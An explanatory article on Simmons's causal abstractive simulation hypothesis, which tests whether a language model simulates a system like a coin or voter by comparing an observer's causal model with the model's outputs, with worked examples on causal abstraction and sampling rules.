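# Causal abstractive simulation: how to test whether a language model simulates another system

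## What it means to say that a language model simulates something

Causal abstractive simulation is a criterion for deciding when a language model simulates another system, such as a coin toss, a voter or a character in a story. It was proposed in a short note, *Heads or Tails* (2025), by Gabriel Simmons, a lecturer at the University of California, Davis, who has recently studied how well language models mimic people. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software then picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The result can be an essay, an answer to a survey question or the single word "Heads". The criterion uses the mathematics of causal models, which describe how the parts of a system produce one another's values and what happens when somebody interferes with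 them.

Researchers already describe language models as simulating many kinds of things. A social scientist, for example, might give a model a short description of a person, ask it a survey question, and treat the reply as an estimate of what such a person would say. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defends this practice but grants that results so far have raised doubts about it. *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues that current simulations mimic the surface of language and leave out the thinking behind it.

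People often argue about whether a language model simulates something without agreeing on what would settle the question. Suppose someone asks a model to toss a coin a thousand times and it reports 510 heads. One person says the model simulated a coin, since the frequencies are about right. Another objects that no physical coin was tossed. A third wants to know what the model would do if the prompt described a coin with two heads. All three can agree on what the transcript contains and still disagree, because each means something different by "simulate".

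### Simulators and role-play

Simmons first met the idea that language models are simulators in "Simulators", a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The blog Astral Codex Ten later retold its argument. In the 2010s, people who worried about advanced AI had sorted it into agents, which pursue a goal without further instruction, genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next one, and oracles, which answer questions. janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, fitted none of these categories because it was trained only to predict text. A good predictor of text can continue a villain's speech as readily as a saint's without sharing the aims of either. janus compared the model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how any arrangement of matter changes over time, and some arrangements are animals that want things, but nobody attributes the wants to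 the laws. In this analogy, the model corresponds to the laws, the text so far is the state of a small world, and the characters in the text are simulacra.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, adopted this vocabulary so that they could keep using ordinary psychological words about chatbots without crediting the software with a mind. They suggested treating a chatbot as something that plays a part. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may confidently name France as the reigning champions. Shanahan and colleagues would rather describe this as playing the part of a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018 than as making an honest mistake.

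Role-play suggests an actor who has studied one character in advance, though, which they thought was misleading. A language model does not commit to a single character. At each step it gives probability to continuations that many different characters might say, and each new token rules out some of those characters. They call the spread of characters still compatible with the text a superposition.

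They illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object at the start. The chatbot, on their account, only produces answers that fit the earlier ones, and when the guesser gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the guesser regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. Someone who plays the game once, straight through, therefore sees nothing that a human player would not do, but someone who regenerates the last reply may see a difference. They note that a chatbot that keeps hidden notes could easily avoid changing its object by writing one down and sticking to it.

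Some readers of janus's essay thought that the word "simulator" explained very little, because almost any system that proceeds step by step seems to qualify. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, looks ahead through possible positions move by move, so in a sense it simulates games, but calling it a simulator doesn't help anyone predict its next move. Defenders replied that the training makes the difference. A language model continues in the manner of whatever text it receives, but AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, would not play on as Carlsen would, because its training led it to play strong moves rather than typical ones. This seems a fair answer to the complaint that everything counts as a simulator. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the word doesn't help with prediction, and one defender conceded that the framing is more convenient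 than thinking directly about next-token prediction but no more accurate.

Another objection was that predicting text must involve a good deal of work inside the model that does not simulate the people who wrote it. For example, a web page might list a scrambled code followed by the password from which somebody computed it. The writer started with the password, but a model that reads from left to right processes the code first and would have to work backwards to predict the password, so imitating the writer's steps would not help. The defenders agreed, and said that the thesis had never been about internal workings. On their account, the simulation is the text unfolding token by token, and the model is the rule that extends it.

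That reply saves the thesis by reducing it to a general perspective on language models. It doesn't provide a way to test whether a given model simulates a given thing. In janus's sense, a model that answers "Heads" to every request for a coin toss is as much a simulator as one that gets the frequencies right.

Simmons (2025), in the working paper *The NaaPS Model for Silicon Sampling*, came closer to a test. Silicon sampling is the use of language models to simulate objects of sociological interest. Simmons imagined a researcher who tells ChatGPT to respond as a 35-year-old male Democrat from the northeastern United States and then interviews it. The answers may well resemble what such a man would say, but ChatGPT can't shake the researcher's hand as he could. Simmons therefore said that one system realizes a "boundedly-realistic simulacrum" of another if it behaves sufficiently like it across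 a stated range of contexts. Stating the range is an improvement, since critics can then tell which failures count. But "sufficiently like" doesn't specify which respects matter, how close the resemblance must be, or who decides.

### Referent, simulator, observer, simulacrum

The September note starts by distinguishing four roles. The *referent* is the system to be simulated, such as a coin or a survey respondent, and may be real or abstract. The *simulator* is the system that does the simulating, here a language model together with its sampling rule, which picks tokens using the model's probabilities. The *observer* prompts the simulator and reads its output as states of the referent. The observer can be one person, a research team that agrees on a reading, or a program to which the team delegates the job. The *simulacrum* is the likeness of the referent that appears to the observer when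 the simulation succeeds.

These terms only partly overlap with the earlier ones. Shanahan and colleagues use "simulacra" for the characters that a simulator can generate, whether or not anyone compares them with an original. For Simmons, a simulacrum must appear to somebody, and in the September note it must also have a referent. The January paper had treated the simulated Democrat as a simulacrum without a referent, because the interview did not correspond to any particular living man. The September note allows kinds of things as referents, so "a Democrat of this description" can now be the referent.

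The observer is the contentious addition. Simmons holds that, for practical purposes, the same system can simulate something for one person but not for another, and supports this by noting that researchers disagree about what language models simulate. This is weak support, since people also disagree about questions that have one answer for everybody. Arguably a better reason is that a language model produces strings of characters, and the string "T" stands for a coin landing tails only if somebody interprets it that way.

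### A causal model of a lamp

Simmons assumes that the observer's understanding of the referent is a causal model.

Picture a hall with a wall switch and a ceiling lamp. Four variables describe it, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Hand* records whether somebody has reached out to turn on the light, *Power* whether the mains supply is working, *Switch* whether the switch is on, and *Lamp* whether the lamp is shining. Nothing in the model accounts for Hand or Power. Their values come from outside, which makes them exogenous variables. Switch and Lamp are endogenous variables, because equations inside the model determine their values:

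$$\text{Switch} = \text{Hand}$$

$$\text{Lamp} = \text{Switch} \times \text{Power}$$

These are structural equations, which means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not the reverse. A context is one complete setting of the exogenous variables. For example, in the context Hand = 1, Power = 0, somebody flicks the switch during a power cut, and the equations give Switch = 1 and Lamp = 0. There are four possible contexts here, and each one fully determines the values of the other variables.

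An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and overrides whatever would normally determine it. Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe this as replacing the variable's equation. If somebody tapes the switch in the on position, Switch = 1 replaces Switch = Hand, and the equation for Lamp stays the same. If somebody unscrews the bulb, Lamp = 0 replaces the equation for Lamp, and the switch still follows the hand. A causal model can also include a list of allowed interventions, which are those that somebody can carry out or has a reason to care about. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of a room with two light bulbs, a window without curtains and a switch that nobody can reach, where people can only intervene by removing bulbs.

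A causal model that includes a probability distribution over contexts is a probabilistic causal model. Suppose somebody reaches for the switch on 30 per cent of evenings, the power works on 90 per cent, and the two are independent. These figures give a probability distribution over contexts, and the chance that the lamp shines is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Interventions change the figures as follows.

| What somebody does | Chance that the switch is on | Chance that the lamp shines |
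|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Tapes the switch on | 1 | 0.90 |
| Unscrews the bulb | 0.30 | 0 |
| Connects the lamp to a battery | 0.30 | 1 |

The last row shows that seeing the lamp lit is different from making it shine. On an ordinary evening, a shining lamp is proof that the switch is on. With the battery connected, the lamp always shines, but the switch is on no more often than before. The top row alone could not have shown this difference. Rubenstein and colleagues state the general point that a causal model implies a family of probability distributions, one for each allowed intervention.

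### Two routes to the same place

An electrician would describe the same hall in more detail, with a metal contact that opens and closes, a current, and a brightness in lumens, the usual unit for a bulb's light output. We need a translation between the two models to determine when the four-variable model is a fair simplification of the electrician's. Suppose a closed contact translates into Switch = 1 and any brightness above 50 lumens into Lamp = 1.

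There are now two ways to get from an intervention in the electrician's model to a result in the simple one. One is to run the detailed model and then translate. Somebody tapes the switch on, the contact closes, current flows if the power is working, the bulb gives off 800 lumens, and 800 lumens translates into Lamp = 1. The other is to translate first and then run the simple model: taping the switch on becomes Switch = 1, and the structural equation yields Lamp = 1 if the power is working. Both routes end at a lamp that shines on 90 per cent of evenings. When they end in the same place for every allowed intervention, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. In symbols close to those of Rubenstein and colleagues, the requirement is

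$$\tau\left(\Pr\nolimits_{\text{detailed}}^{\,i}\right) = \Pr\nolimits_{\text{simple}}^{\,\omega(i)}$$

for every allowed intervention $i$ on the detailed model. Here $\Pr^{\,i}$ is the distribution of outcomes after the intervention, $\tau$ translates detailed states into simple ones, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions.

The requirement fails, for example, if the electrician's model includes a dimmer and somebody turns it almost to zero. The simple model yields a shining lamp because the contact is closed and the power is on, but the detailed model yields 16 lumens, which translates into a dark lamp. The results differ because "switch on" now groups together states with different effects.

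Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. Researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol was a cause of heart disease, but their experiments contradicted one another. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL harms the heart while HDL protects it. Two diets can therefore raise total cholesterol by the same amount but have opposite effects on the patient, so a causal model that contains only total cholesterol can't correctly predict the effects of both.

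Whether an abstraction holds also depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where a campaign can run either of two advertisements, both or neither. A coarse model that keeps only each group's vote total and the winner works well if the advertisements are the only thing anyone can change. If someone can also force voter 3 to vote yes, it is unclear what that intervention would correspond to in the coarse model, which has no individual voters. Beckers and Halpern thought the definition of Rubenstein and colleagues was too loose in several ways, and proposed a series of stricter ones.

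### The proposal and its standing

Simmons proposes that a language model simulates a system for an observer if the observer's causal model of that system is a causal abstraction of the language model. The language model corresponds to the electrician's detailed description, and the observer's causal model of a coin or a voter corresponds to the four-variable description.

This is a slightly unusual use of causal abstraction. In the lamp, cholesterol and election examples, both models describe the same thing at different levels of detail. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) also keeps to a single system. It makes the theory a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find understandable algorithms that faithfully simplify the inner workings of an AI model. In Simmons's proposal, the detailed model describes a language model and the coarse one describes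 a coin. The two are connected only by the observer's decision about how to represent the coin in a prompt and how to read the reply. The proposal considers only the text that goes into the network and the text that comes out, not the network's inner workings.

Simmons uses a single example in the note, a fair coin toss, and says it is meant to illustrate the hypothesis, not to argue for it. Simmons lists the background assumptions, including the one about observers, "without argument", but cites supporting literature, and leaves the case for the hypothesis to future work. The publication list *Gabriel Simmons*, on a bibliography site for computer scientists, covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the September note but no paper that supplies the promised arguments.

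## The condition that has to be met

Under Simmons's Causal Abstractive Simulation Hypothesis, a simulator $L$ simulates a referent $R$ for an observer $O$ if $M_O$, the observer's causal model of the referent, is a causal abstraction of $L$. It makes sense to read this "if" as "if and only if", because Simmons goes on to treat language models that miss the condition as failed simulators. On a strict reading of "if", missing the condition would not show that a simulation had failed.

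Applying the hypothesis requires a definition of "causal abstraction". Researchers have proposed a series of definitions since 2017, some much stricter than others, and Simmons uses none of them unchanged.

### From "sufficiently similar" to a causal model

The January 2025 working paper contained an earlier version of this idea, the "boundedly-realistic simulacrum", which only had to behave sufficiently like the original within stated bounds. In that paper, Simmons compared a language model's abilities to Swiss cheese. Most of the cheese is good enough, but a researcher gets invalid results if the situations they need overlap with a hole. Some holes, like the missing handshake, are easy to foresee, but others are harder to predict. For example, certain rare tokens, known as glitch tokens, set off behaviour that nobody would expect from a helpful assistant. The paper also contained a first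 version of the coin, a model trained only on random strings of H and T. People could use it to decide who takes out the trash, but they couldn't turn a screw with it as they could with a real penny.

The September definition replaces the loose parts of the January definition with things an observer can write down. It replaces the bounds with probabilities over situations, and "sufficiently similar" with a distance and a cut-off. Simmons also adds a rule for putting a situation into a prompt and a rule for reading the reply. The observer now needs a causal model, so they have to specify what would happen if somebody interfered with the referent, as well as how it typically behaves.

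Two of the changes do more than make the definition more precise. Under the January definition, a simulator could not fail in any situation within the bounds, however rare. The September definition uses a probability distribution, so a situation that rarely comes up has little effect on the result. More importantly, the January definition compared the simulator with the original itself, while the September definition compares it with what the observer believes about the original. Simmons was already leaning that way in January. The test for the simulated Democrat was whether its replies matched what a researcher would expect from a real one, but the definition didn't include that expectation, which appeared only in the discussion.

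### What the observer supplies

The referent has a true causal structure, which Simmons writes as the causal model $M_R$. Neither the observer nor the simulator can inspect it directly. The simulator is a probabilistic causal model, $M_L$. The observer can set some of its exogenous variables and read all of its endogenous variables. For a language model, this means the observer can set the words of the prompt, but not the random numbers used in sampling, and can read the output.

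The observer has five parts:

- $M_O$, a causal model of the referent as the observer imagines or infers it
- a probability for each context of the referent
- a probability for each intervention on the referent, which may depend on the context
- the prompt distribution, which gives the probability that the observer puts a given context and intervention into a particular prompt
- the output mapping $\tau_O$, which assigns a state of the referent to each output

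Suppose an observer wants a language model to simulate the hall with the lamp. Their $M_O$ is the four-variable model, in which somebody reaches for the switch on 30 per cent of evenings and the power works on 90 per cent. Somebody also tapes the switch in the on position on 20 per cent of evenings, regardless of the context, and nobody intervenes on the others. (The probability of an intervention could instead depend on the context, for example if people only fetch a battery during a power cut.) The observer describes an evening in a prompt, asks whether the switch is on and whether the lamp is shining, and reads the answer "on, shining" as Switch = 1, Lamp = 1.

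The output mapping has to cover every possible output, but a language model can always reply with something the observer hadn't planned for. Geiger and colleagues allow mappings with gaps and count the match as false if a result falls in a gap. Simmons does much the same in one example, where a model fails because the observer's mapping doesn't cover its replies.

### How often each prompt occurs

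The observer's beliefs and prompting habits together determine how often the language model receives each prompt. Write $p$ for a prompt, $u$ for a context of the referent and $i$ for an intervention on it. Then

$$\Pr(p) = \sum_{u}\sum_{i}\Pr(p \mid u, i)\,\Pr(i \mid u)\,\Pr(u).$$

In one context, somebody reaches for the switch and the power is working. This context has probability 0.27, and nobody interferes on 80 per cent of such evenings. If the observer describes half of the evenings without interference with the words "Someone flicks the switch and the power is on", and uses these words for no others, then every other term in the sum is zero and the prompt has probability 0.27 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.108.

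A less careful observer might write "Describe the hall this evening" every time. The sum then has eight positive terms, one for each of the four contexts with and without the tape, and they add up to 1.

These two observers have the same beliefs about the hall but set the language model very different tasks. The detailed prompts only require it to produce what follows from the context, while the lazy prompt requires it to produce shining lamps at the right rate, which depends on household habits it probably didn't learn in training. Simmons's coin prompts, such as "flip a coin", are also lazy, but the right rate for a coin is common knowledge. So a claim that a language model simulates something is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt distribution.

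The output also depends on the random numbers. Simmons assumes that they are independent of the prompt, so that the probability of a prompt $p$ together with random numbers $r$ is a simple product:

$$\Pr\nolimits_L(p, r) = \Pr(p)\times\Pr(r).$$

The observer can't look at the random numbers before choosing a prompt, and the simulator can't adjust the numbers to suit the prompt. Suppose two prompts each yield heads half of the time, but low numbers give heads after one prompt and tails after the other. A program that could read the numbers in advance could get heads every time by choosing the prompt accordingly, even though the language model is fair on either prompt.

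### The match

The condition itself is one equation:

$$M_O(\Pr\nolimits_O) = \tau_O\big(M_L(\Pr\nolimits_L)\big).$$

Both sides are probability distributions over the endogenous variables of the referent. The observer gets the left side by running their own model of the referent, and the right side by sending prompts at the rates just calculated, collecting the outputs and translating them with $\tau_O$. The language model simulates the referent for this observer if the two distributions are the same.

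For the hall, the endogenous variables are Switch and Lamp, so the equation compares the chances of each combination of the two. With the tape on 20 per cent of evenings, the observer expects the switch to be on and the lamp shining with probability 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.396. Similar sums give 0.044 for a dark lamp with the switch on and 0.56 for a dark lamp with the switch off. The lamp should never shine with the switch off. A language model that reported shining lamps at the right rate but often paired them with a switch that was off would fail.

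There is a gap in the definition here. Simmons describes the left side as what follows from the observer's structural equations and distribution over contexts, and doesn't mention interventions, although interventions do affect the prompts. Read literally, the left side for the hall ignores the tape and gives the three combinations probabilities of 0.27, 0.03 and 0.70. A language model that got every single evening right would then fail, because its outputs would include the evenings with tape. The obvious repair is to apply the interventions on both sides, so that the left side becomes the distribution of $M_O(u, i)$ when the observer draws both $u$ and $i$ at the rates they believe in. Simmons's own example never runs into the problem, because the observer there could place the coin by hand but never does. (Placing the coin by hand sets an exogenous variable, so one could also handle it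 by changing the distribution over contexts. That wouldn't work for the tape, which replaces an equation.)

Real language models will hardly ever match exactly, so Simmons adds an approximate version:

$$d\Big(M_O(\Pr\nolimits_O),\ \tau_O\big(M_L(\Pr\nolimits_L)\big)\Big) < \varepsilon.$$

Here $d$ is a distance between probability distributions, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is greater than 0. Simmons leaves both open but tests the coin with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose that the language model's outputs for the hall translate into probabilities of 0.43, 0.05 and 0.50 for the three combinations that should occur, and 0.02 for the one that shouldn't. The distance is half of 0.034 + 0.006 + 0.06 + 0.02, which is 0.06. An observer with a tolerance of 0.1 would accept this as an approximate simulation, but one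 with a tolerance of 0.05 would not.

### Earlier definitions of causal abstraction

Simmons took most of this framework from earlier work on pairs of causal models, a detailed one, $M_L$, and a coarse one, $M_H$. The loosest of the earlier definitions is the exact transformation of Rubenstein and colleagues, which requires the two routes from a detailed intervention to a coarse result to agree for every allowed intervention. They also put two conditions on $\omega$, the translation of interventions. Every coarse intervention must have at least one detailed counterpart, so that it can be carried out. And $\omega$ must preserve order, so if one intervention is part of another, as taping the switch is part of taping the switch and unscrewing the bulb, its translation must be part of the other's translation.

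Beckers and Halpern objected that a convenient choice of probabilities can do most of the work, to the point where two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other. Their uniform transformation therefore requires that, whatever the probabilities of the detailed contexts, some probabilities for the coarse contexts make the match exact. They proved that this amounts to having a function $\tau_{\mathcal U}$ from detailed contexts to coarse ones such that

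$$\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_{\mathcal U}(u),\, \omega(i)\big)$$

for every detailed context $u$ and every allowed intervention $i$. The models have to agree context by context, and not only on average.

They also objected that the modeller could choose $\omega$ freely, since a clever choice can pair interventions that have little to do with each other. In a $\tau$-abstraction, the translation of states, $\tau$, determines the translation of interventions, written $\omega_\tau$. A detailed intervention translates into a coarse one if $\tau$ maps the detailed states compatible with the first onto exactly the coarse states compatible with the second. For example, $\tau$ maps the states with a closed contact onto exactly the states with Switch = 1, so closing the contact translates into setting Switch to 1. Every coarse state must also be the translation of some detailed state, so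 the coarse model cannot contain possibilities that the detailed one lacks.

Under this rule, an intervention that changes the lamp in the hall can translate into doing nothing. Suppose the electrician's model has variables for the contact, the current and the brightness, and the translation ignores the current. The rule depends only on which values are possible, not on the equations, so when somebody cuts the current, it still allows the contact to be open or closed and the lamp to be bright or dark. Cutting the current therefore translates into doing nothing, even though it darkens the lamp. As a result, the simple model is a $\tau$-abstraction only if the list of allowed interventions leaves out cutting the current. Beckers and Halpern found the same difficulty with an object that has a mass, a height and a velocity in the detailed model and only two kinds of energy in the coarse one.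 Changing the mass translates into doing nothing, although it changes both energies.

A strong $\tau$-abstraction doesn't let the modeller leave such interventions out. The equation must hold for every detailed intervention that the rule can translate, and the translations must include every possible intervention on the coarse model. A constructive abstraction must also compute each coarse variable from a separate cluster of detailed variables. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) calls exact transformation "unconstrained" by comparison, because an exact transformation doesn't guarantee any relationship between particular coarse variables and particular detailed ones.

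Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice, and conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from technical exceptions. John Wentworth doubted this in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* and proposed a counterexample in which one detailed variable shuffles the others, so that several coarse variables all depend on it. Ordinary prose has a similar feature. In "the switch is on and the lamp is dark", the fourth word gives the state of the switch and the ninth that of the lamp. In "the lamp is dark though the switch is on", the positions are swapped. No fixed division of the output into switch words and lamp words works for both sentences. An observer who insisted on constructive abstraction would therefore have to make the language model answer in a fixed format. Simmons's $\tau_O$ can handle both sentences because it is applied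 to the output as a whole.

All of these definitions require perfect agreement. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, relaxed this, because coarse models in science are rarely exact. They noted that the right distance depends on the application, since one researcher may care about errors in a person's predicted height and another may not. Their first version measured the worst case over detailed interventions, but this seemed too harsh for many purposes. People who set a room to 70°F don't worry about the possibility of superheating one corner and freezing the rest until the average comes out right. So they introduced an intervention distribution, $\Pr(i \mid j)$, which gives the probability that somebody carries out the coarse intervention $j$ by means of the detailed intervention $i$. The requirement becomes

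$$\min_{\tau_{\mathcal U}}\ \max_{j}\ \sum_{u}\Pr\nolimits_L(u)\sum_{i}\Pr(i \mid j)\; d\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\ M_H\big(\tau_{\mathcal U}(u),\,j\big)\Big)\ \le\ \alpha.$$

For each coarse intervention, one averages the distance between the two models' results over contexts and over ways of carrying out the intervention. The score is the largest of these averages, under the pairing of contexts that makes it as small as possible while respecting the contexts' probabilities.

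| Definition | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | $\tau(\Pr_L^{\,i}) = \Pr_H^{\,\omega(i)}$ for every allowed $i$ |
| Uniform transformation | For every $\Pr_L$, some $\Pr_H$ makes $M_H$ an exact transformation of $M_L$ |
| $\tau$-abstraction | $\tau(M_L(u,i)) = M_H(\tau_{\mathcal U}(u), \omega_\tau(i))$ for every $u$ and allowed $i$; $\tau$ and $\tau_{\mathcal U}$ reach every coarse state and context |
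| Strong $\tau$-abstraction | A $\tau$-abstraction that allows every $i$ for which $\omega_\tau(i)$ exists; in addition, every possible coarse intervention must be $\omega_\tau(i)$ for some $i$ |
| Constructive abstraction | A strong $\tau$-abstraction with $\tau = (\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n)$, one separate cluster of detailed variables for each coarse variable |
| Approximate abstraction with an intervention distribution | Average distance of at most $\alpha$ for the worst coarse intervention |
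| Causal abstractive simulation | $M_O(\Pr_O) = \tau_O(M_L(\Pr_L))$ |

Researchers still use this family. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), for instance, uses an approximate transformation with error $\eta$, where $\eta = 0$ gives the exact transformation. But Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report that there is no consensus on which definition suits which situation, so Simmons was not departing from an agreed standard.

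### Where Simmons departs from them

In the earlier definitions, a function translates the detailed system's contexts and interventions up into coarse terms. Simmons's observer instead translates a coarse state, such as a coin about to land heads, down into a prompt, with some randomness in the wording. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) reviewed the existing definitions and mentioned random maps from coarse to detailed models only as something that might be of interest. But Simmons is not the only one to translate downwards. Lorenz and Tull argue that many of the usual definitions are, more fundamentally, maps from coarse questions to detailed ones.

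The prompt distribution most resembles the intervention distribution of Beckers and colleagues, which also maps from coarse to detailed. But theirs gives positive probability only to detailed interventions that translate back into the original coarse one. Simmons has no such requirement, so one prompt can stand for several states of the referent, as "flip a coin" does for both states of the coin. A function from prompts to coin states couldn't allow this, since it would have to assign each prompt a single state. One could recover a function by including the random numbers, so that "flip a coin" with a low number translates into a coin about to land heads. But the observer couldn't do this translation, because they never see the numbers.

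An intervention on the referent is only another prompt for the language model. Taping the switch, for example, replaces an equation in the observer's model but overrides nothing inside the language model. Simmons does not use interventions on the language model in the final condition.

The largest departure is that the condition compares a single pair of distributions. Rubenstein and colleagues require a match for each allowed intervention. Beckers and colleagues average over much else, but still judge an abstraction by its worst coarse intervention. Simmons averages over the interventions as well, so errors can cancel. If the observer unscrews the bulb in half of the prompts and connects the battery in the other half, a language model that mixes up the two will still produce the right overall proportions. An intervention that the observer never puts into a prompt has no effect on the result.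 In the coin example, the observer never intervenes, so the condition amounts to an exact transformation with "do nothing" as the only allowed intervention. Beckers and Halpern had criticised that setting as too permissive.

The hypothesis requires the observer's model to be a causal abstraction of the language model. Simmons's equation is supposed to make the hypothesis precise, but on most earlier definitions of causal abstraction, a language model could satisfy the equation without meeting this requirement. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still reject the equation as a test of it, which seems right whenever the observer cares about the effects of interventions.

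Finally, the condition refers to an observer. Beckers and Halpern had already remarked that which differences count as inessential depends partly on the observer, but they didn't include one in their definitions. Their constructive abstraction holds between two models if some suitable $\tau$ exists, whereas Simmons requires that the observer's own translation work.

### An observer who is wrong about the coin

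Neither the exact condition nor the approximate one includes $M_R$, the true causal model of the referent. Suppose that a coin is fair but an observer believes it lands heads 70 per cent of the time, so their $M_O$ gives heads a probability of 0.7. If a language model answers "Heads" to 70 per cent of their prompts, the two sides of the equation are identical, and the language model simulates the fair coin for this observer. A language model that answers "Heads" half of the time is at a distance of 0.2, so it fails for any tolerance up to 0.2. If the observer later learns that the coin is fair, the first language model stops simulating it and the second one starts, even though neither the coin nor the language models have changed.

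Simmons doesn't discuss this case, but it follows directly from the definitions and isn't obviously a mistake. Simmons wrote the note partly to find a formal model of why researchers disagree, and cites three papers that treat language models as simulators of people and one that argues against it. Under the definition, two researchers can look for the source of their disagreement by comparing their models of the referent, their prompts, their output mappings and their tolerances, which is more useful than arguing about the word "simulate". Some disagreements will remain. Someone who objects that no physical coin was tossed is rejecting the hypothesis, so correcting one of these items won't resolve the objection.

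Because the condition leaves out $M_R$, it can also cover characters in stories. If a reader asks a language model to continue as a detective from a novel, there is no real detective whose behaviour could settle whether it did so correctly. There is only the book and what readers expect from it. Similarly, Simmons described the coin in the January paper as a simulacrum without a referent because it stood for no particular coin. The September definition formally gives every referent a causal model, but the condition doesn't use that model, so it doesn't matter if nobody can specify it.

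A further argument is that the observer couldn't check a condition containing $M_R$, because the observer has no direct access to $M_R$. This argument is weak, because people often test beliefs about things they can't access directly. A fair coin has less than a one in a thousand chance of giving more than 550 heads in a thousand tosses, so the observer who believes the chance of heads is 70 per cent could discover the mistake fairly quickly.

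When the referent is real, the definition departs from what most people mean by simulation. An engineer who misunderstands an aircraft's aerodynamics and builds a flight simulator to match has not simulated the aircraft, even if the simulator flies exactly as the engineer expects. The definition also creates a more practical problem, because researchers often use simulations to learn something new. If the observer is wrong, a simulator that could have corrected them fails the condition, while one with the same error meets it. This is a particular risk with language models, since the observer and the model may have picked up the same misconception from the same sources.

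The argument from disagreement doesn't really count against including $M_R$. The definition can explain why two people disagree by including what each of them believes, but it doesn't follow that neither of them can be wrong.

The note contains most of what a stricter condition would need, although Simmons doesn't propose one. The observer's model could be required to be a causal abstraction of the referent as well as of the language model. This takes two additions. $M_R$ as Simmons defines it has no probabilities over contexts, so it doesn't even determine how often the coin lands heads, and somebody would have to supply them as $\Pr_R$. It may also contain details that the observer ignores, such as the position of the tosser's hand, so it needs its own translation $\tau_R$ into the observer's terms. The extra requirement is then

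$$d\Big(\tau_R\big(M_R(\Pr\nolimits_R)\big),\ M_O(\Pr\nolimits_O)\Big) < \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error that is acceptable in the observer's beliefs. With total variation distance, errors add up at worst, so a language model that meets both requirements is within $\delta + \varepsilon$ of the referent itself. The observer who believes in 70 per cent is off by 0.2 and fails for any $\delta$ up to that, whatever the language model does.

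Fictional characters can't be observed, so the second match can't be required for them, and Simmons's condition is probably the best available. For coins, voters and anything else people can observe, it seems better to treat Simmons's condition as defining what *looks* like a simulation to a given observer, and to call the simulation accurate only if the second match also holds.

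## Describing the language model and the observer as causal models

The match equation compares two causal models, so testing a real language model requires writing both down first. The descriptions should be complete enough for someone else to run the same test and get the same result, apart from chance variation. This is easy for a coin and a toy language model, but the systems people use today require more decisions.

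### The language model's equations

Simmons writes the model's next-token probabilities as $P$ and the sampling rule as a function, Sample, which takes those probabilities and returns one token. Sampling is usually random, but structural equations are deterministic, so Simmons moves the randomness outside the function. Software that samples tokens gets its randomness from a generator, which returns a number between 0 and 1 on each call. If these numbers are treated as inputs to Sample, it always returns the same token for the same inputs.

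For a prompt of $n$ tokens and a reply of $m$ tokens, the exogenous variables are the prompt tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and one random number for each step of the reply, $r_{n+1}, \dots, r_{n+m}$. The endogenous variables are the reply's tokens, $w_{n+1}, \dots, w_{n+m}$. (In Simmons's own formulas the two lengths swap places partway through, but nothing depends on this.) Each token of the reply has the structural equation

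$$w_i = \text{Sample}\big(P(\,\cdot \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),\ r_i\big),$$

and each $r_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the prompt is "flip a coin" and the reply is one token long, there are four exogenous variables, namely three words and $r_4$, and a single equation for $w_4$.

Specifying $P$ doesn't require writing it out in full. For a real model, naming the network is enough, because the network computes $P$. A toy model requires only the probabilities of what can follow each prompt the observer might use.

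Suppose that after "flip a coin" the network gives "Heads" a probability of 0.48, "Tails" 0.42 and "Sure" 0.06, and spreads the remaining 0.04 over all other tokens. Greedy sampling returns the most probable token and ignores the random number. Top-2 sampling keeps the two most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which gives "Heads" 0.48 / 0.90 ≈ 0.533 and "Tails" 0.467. A standard way to then turn the random number $r$ into a token is to put the tokens in order, add their probabilities one by one, and return the first token at which the running total reaches $r$. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes this method as a classical sampler. It also works on the full distribution.

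| Sampling rule | $r_4 = 0.50$ | $r_4 = 0.71$ | $r_4 = 0.93$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Heads | Heads | Heads |
| Top-2 | Heads | Tails | Tails |
| Full distribution | Tails | Tails | Sure |

Over many tosses, this network produces "Heads" every time under greedy sampling, 53.3 per cent of the time under top-2 sampling and 48 per cent of the time under full sampling. The sampling rule therefore has to be part of the simulator, so the same network with a different sampling rule is a different simulator.

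The same goes for temperature, a setting that makes the distribution flatter or more peaked before Sample uses it. A temperature of $T$ raises all the probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales them. In the example, the top-2 chance of "Heads" rises from 0.533 to 0.566 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.517 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the result approaches greedy sampling.

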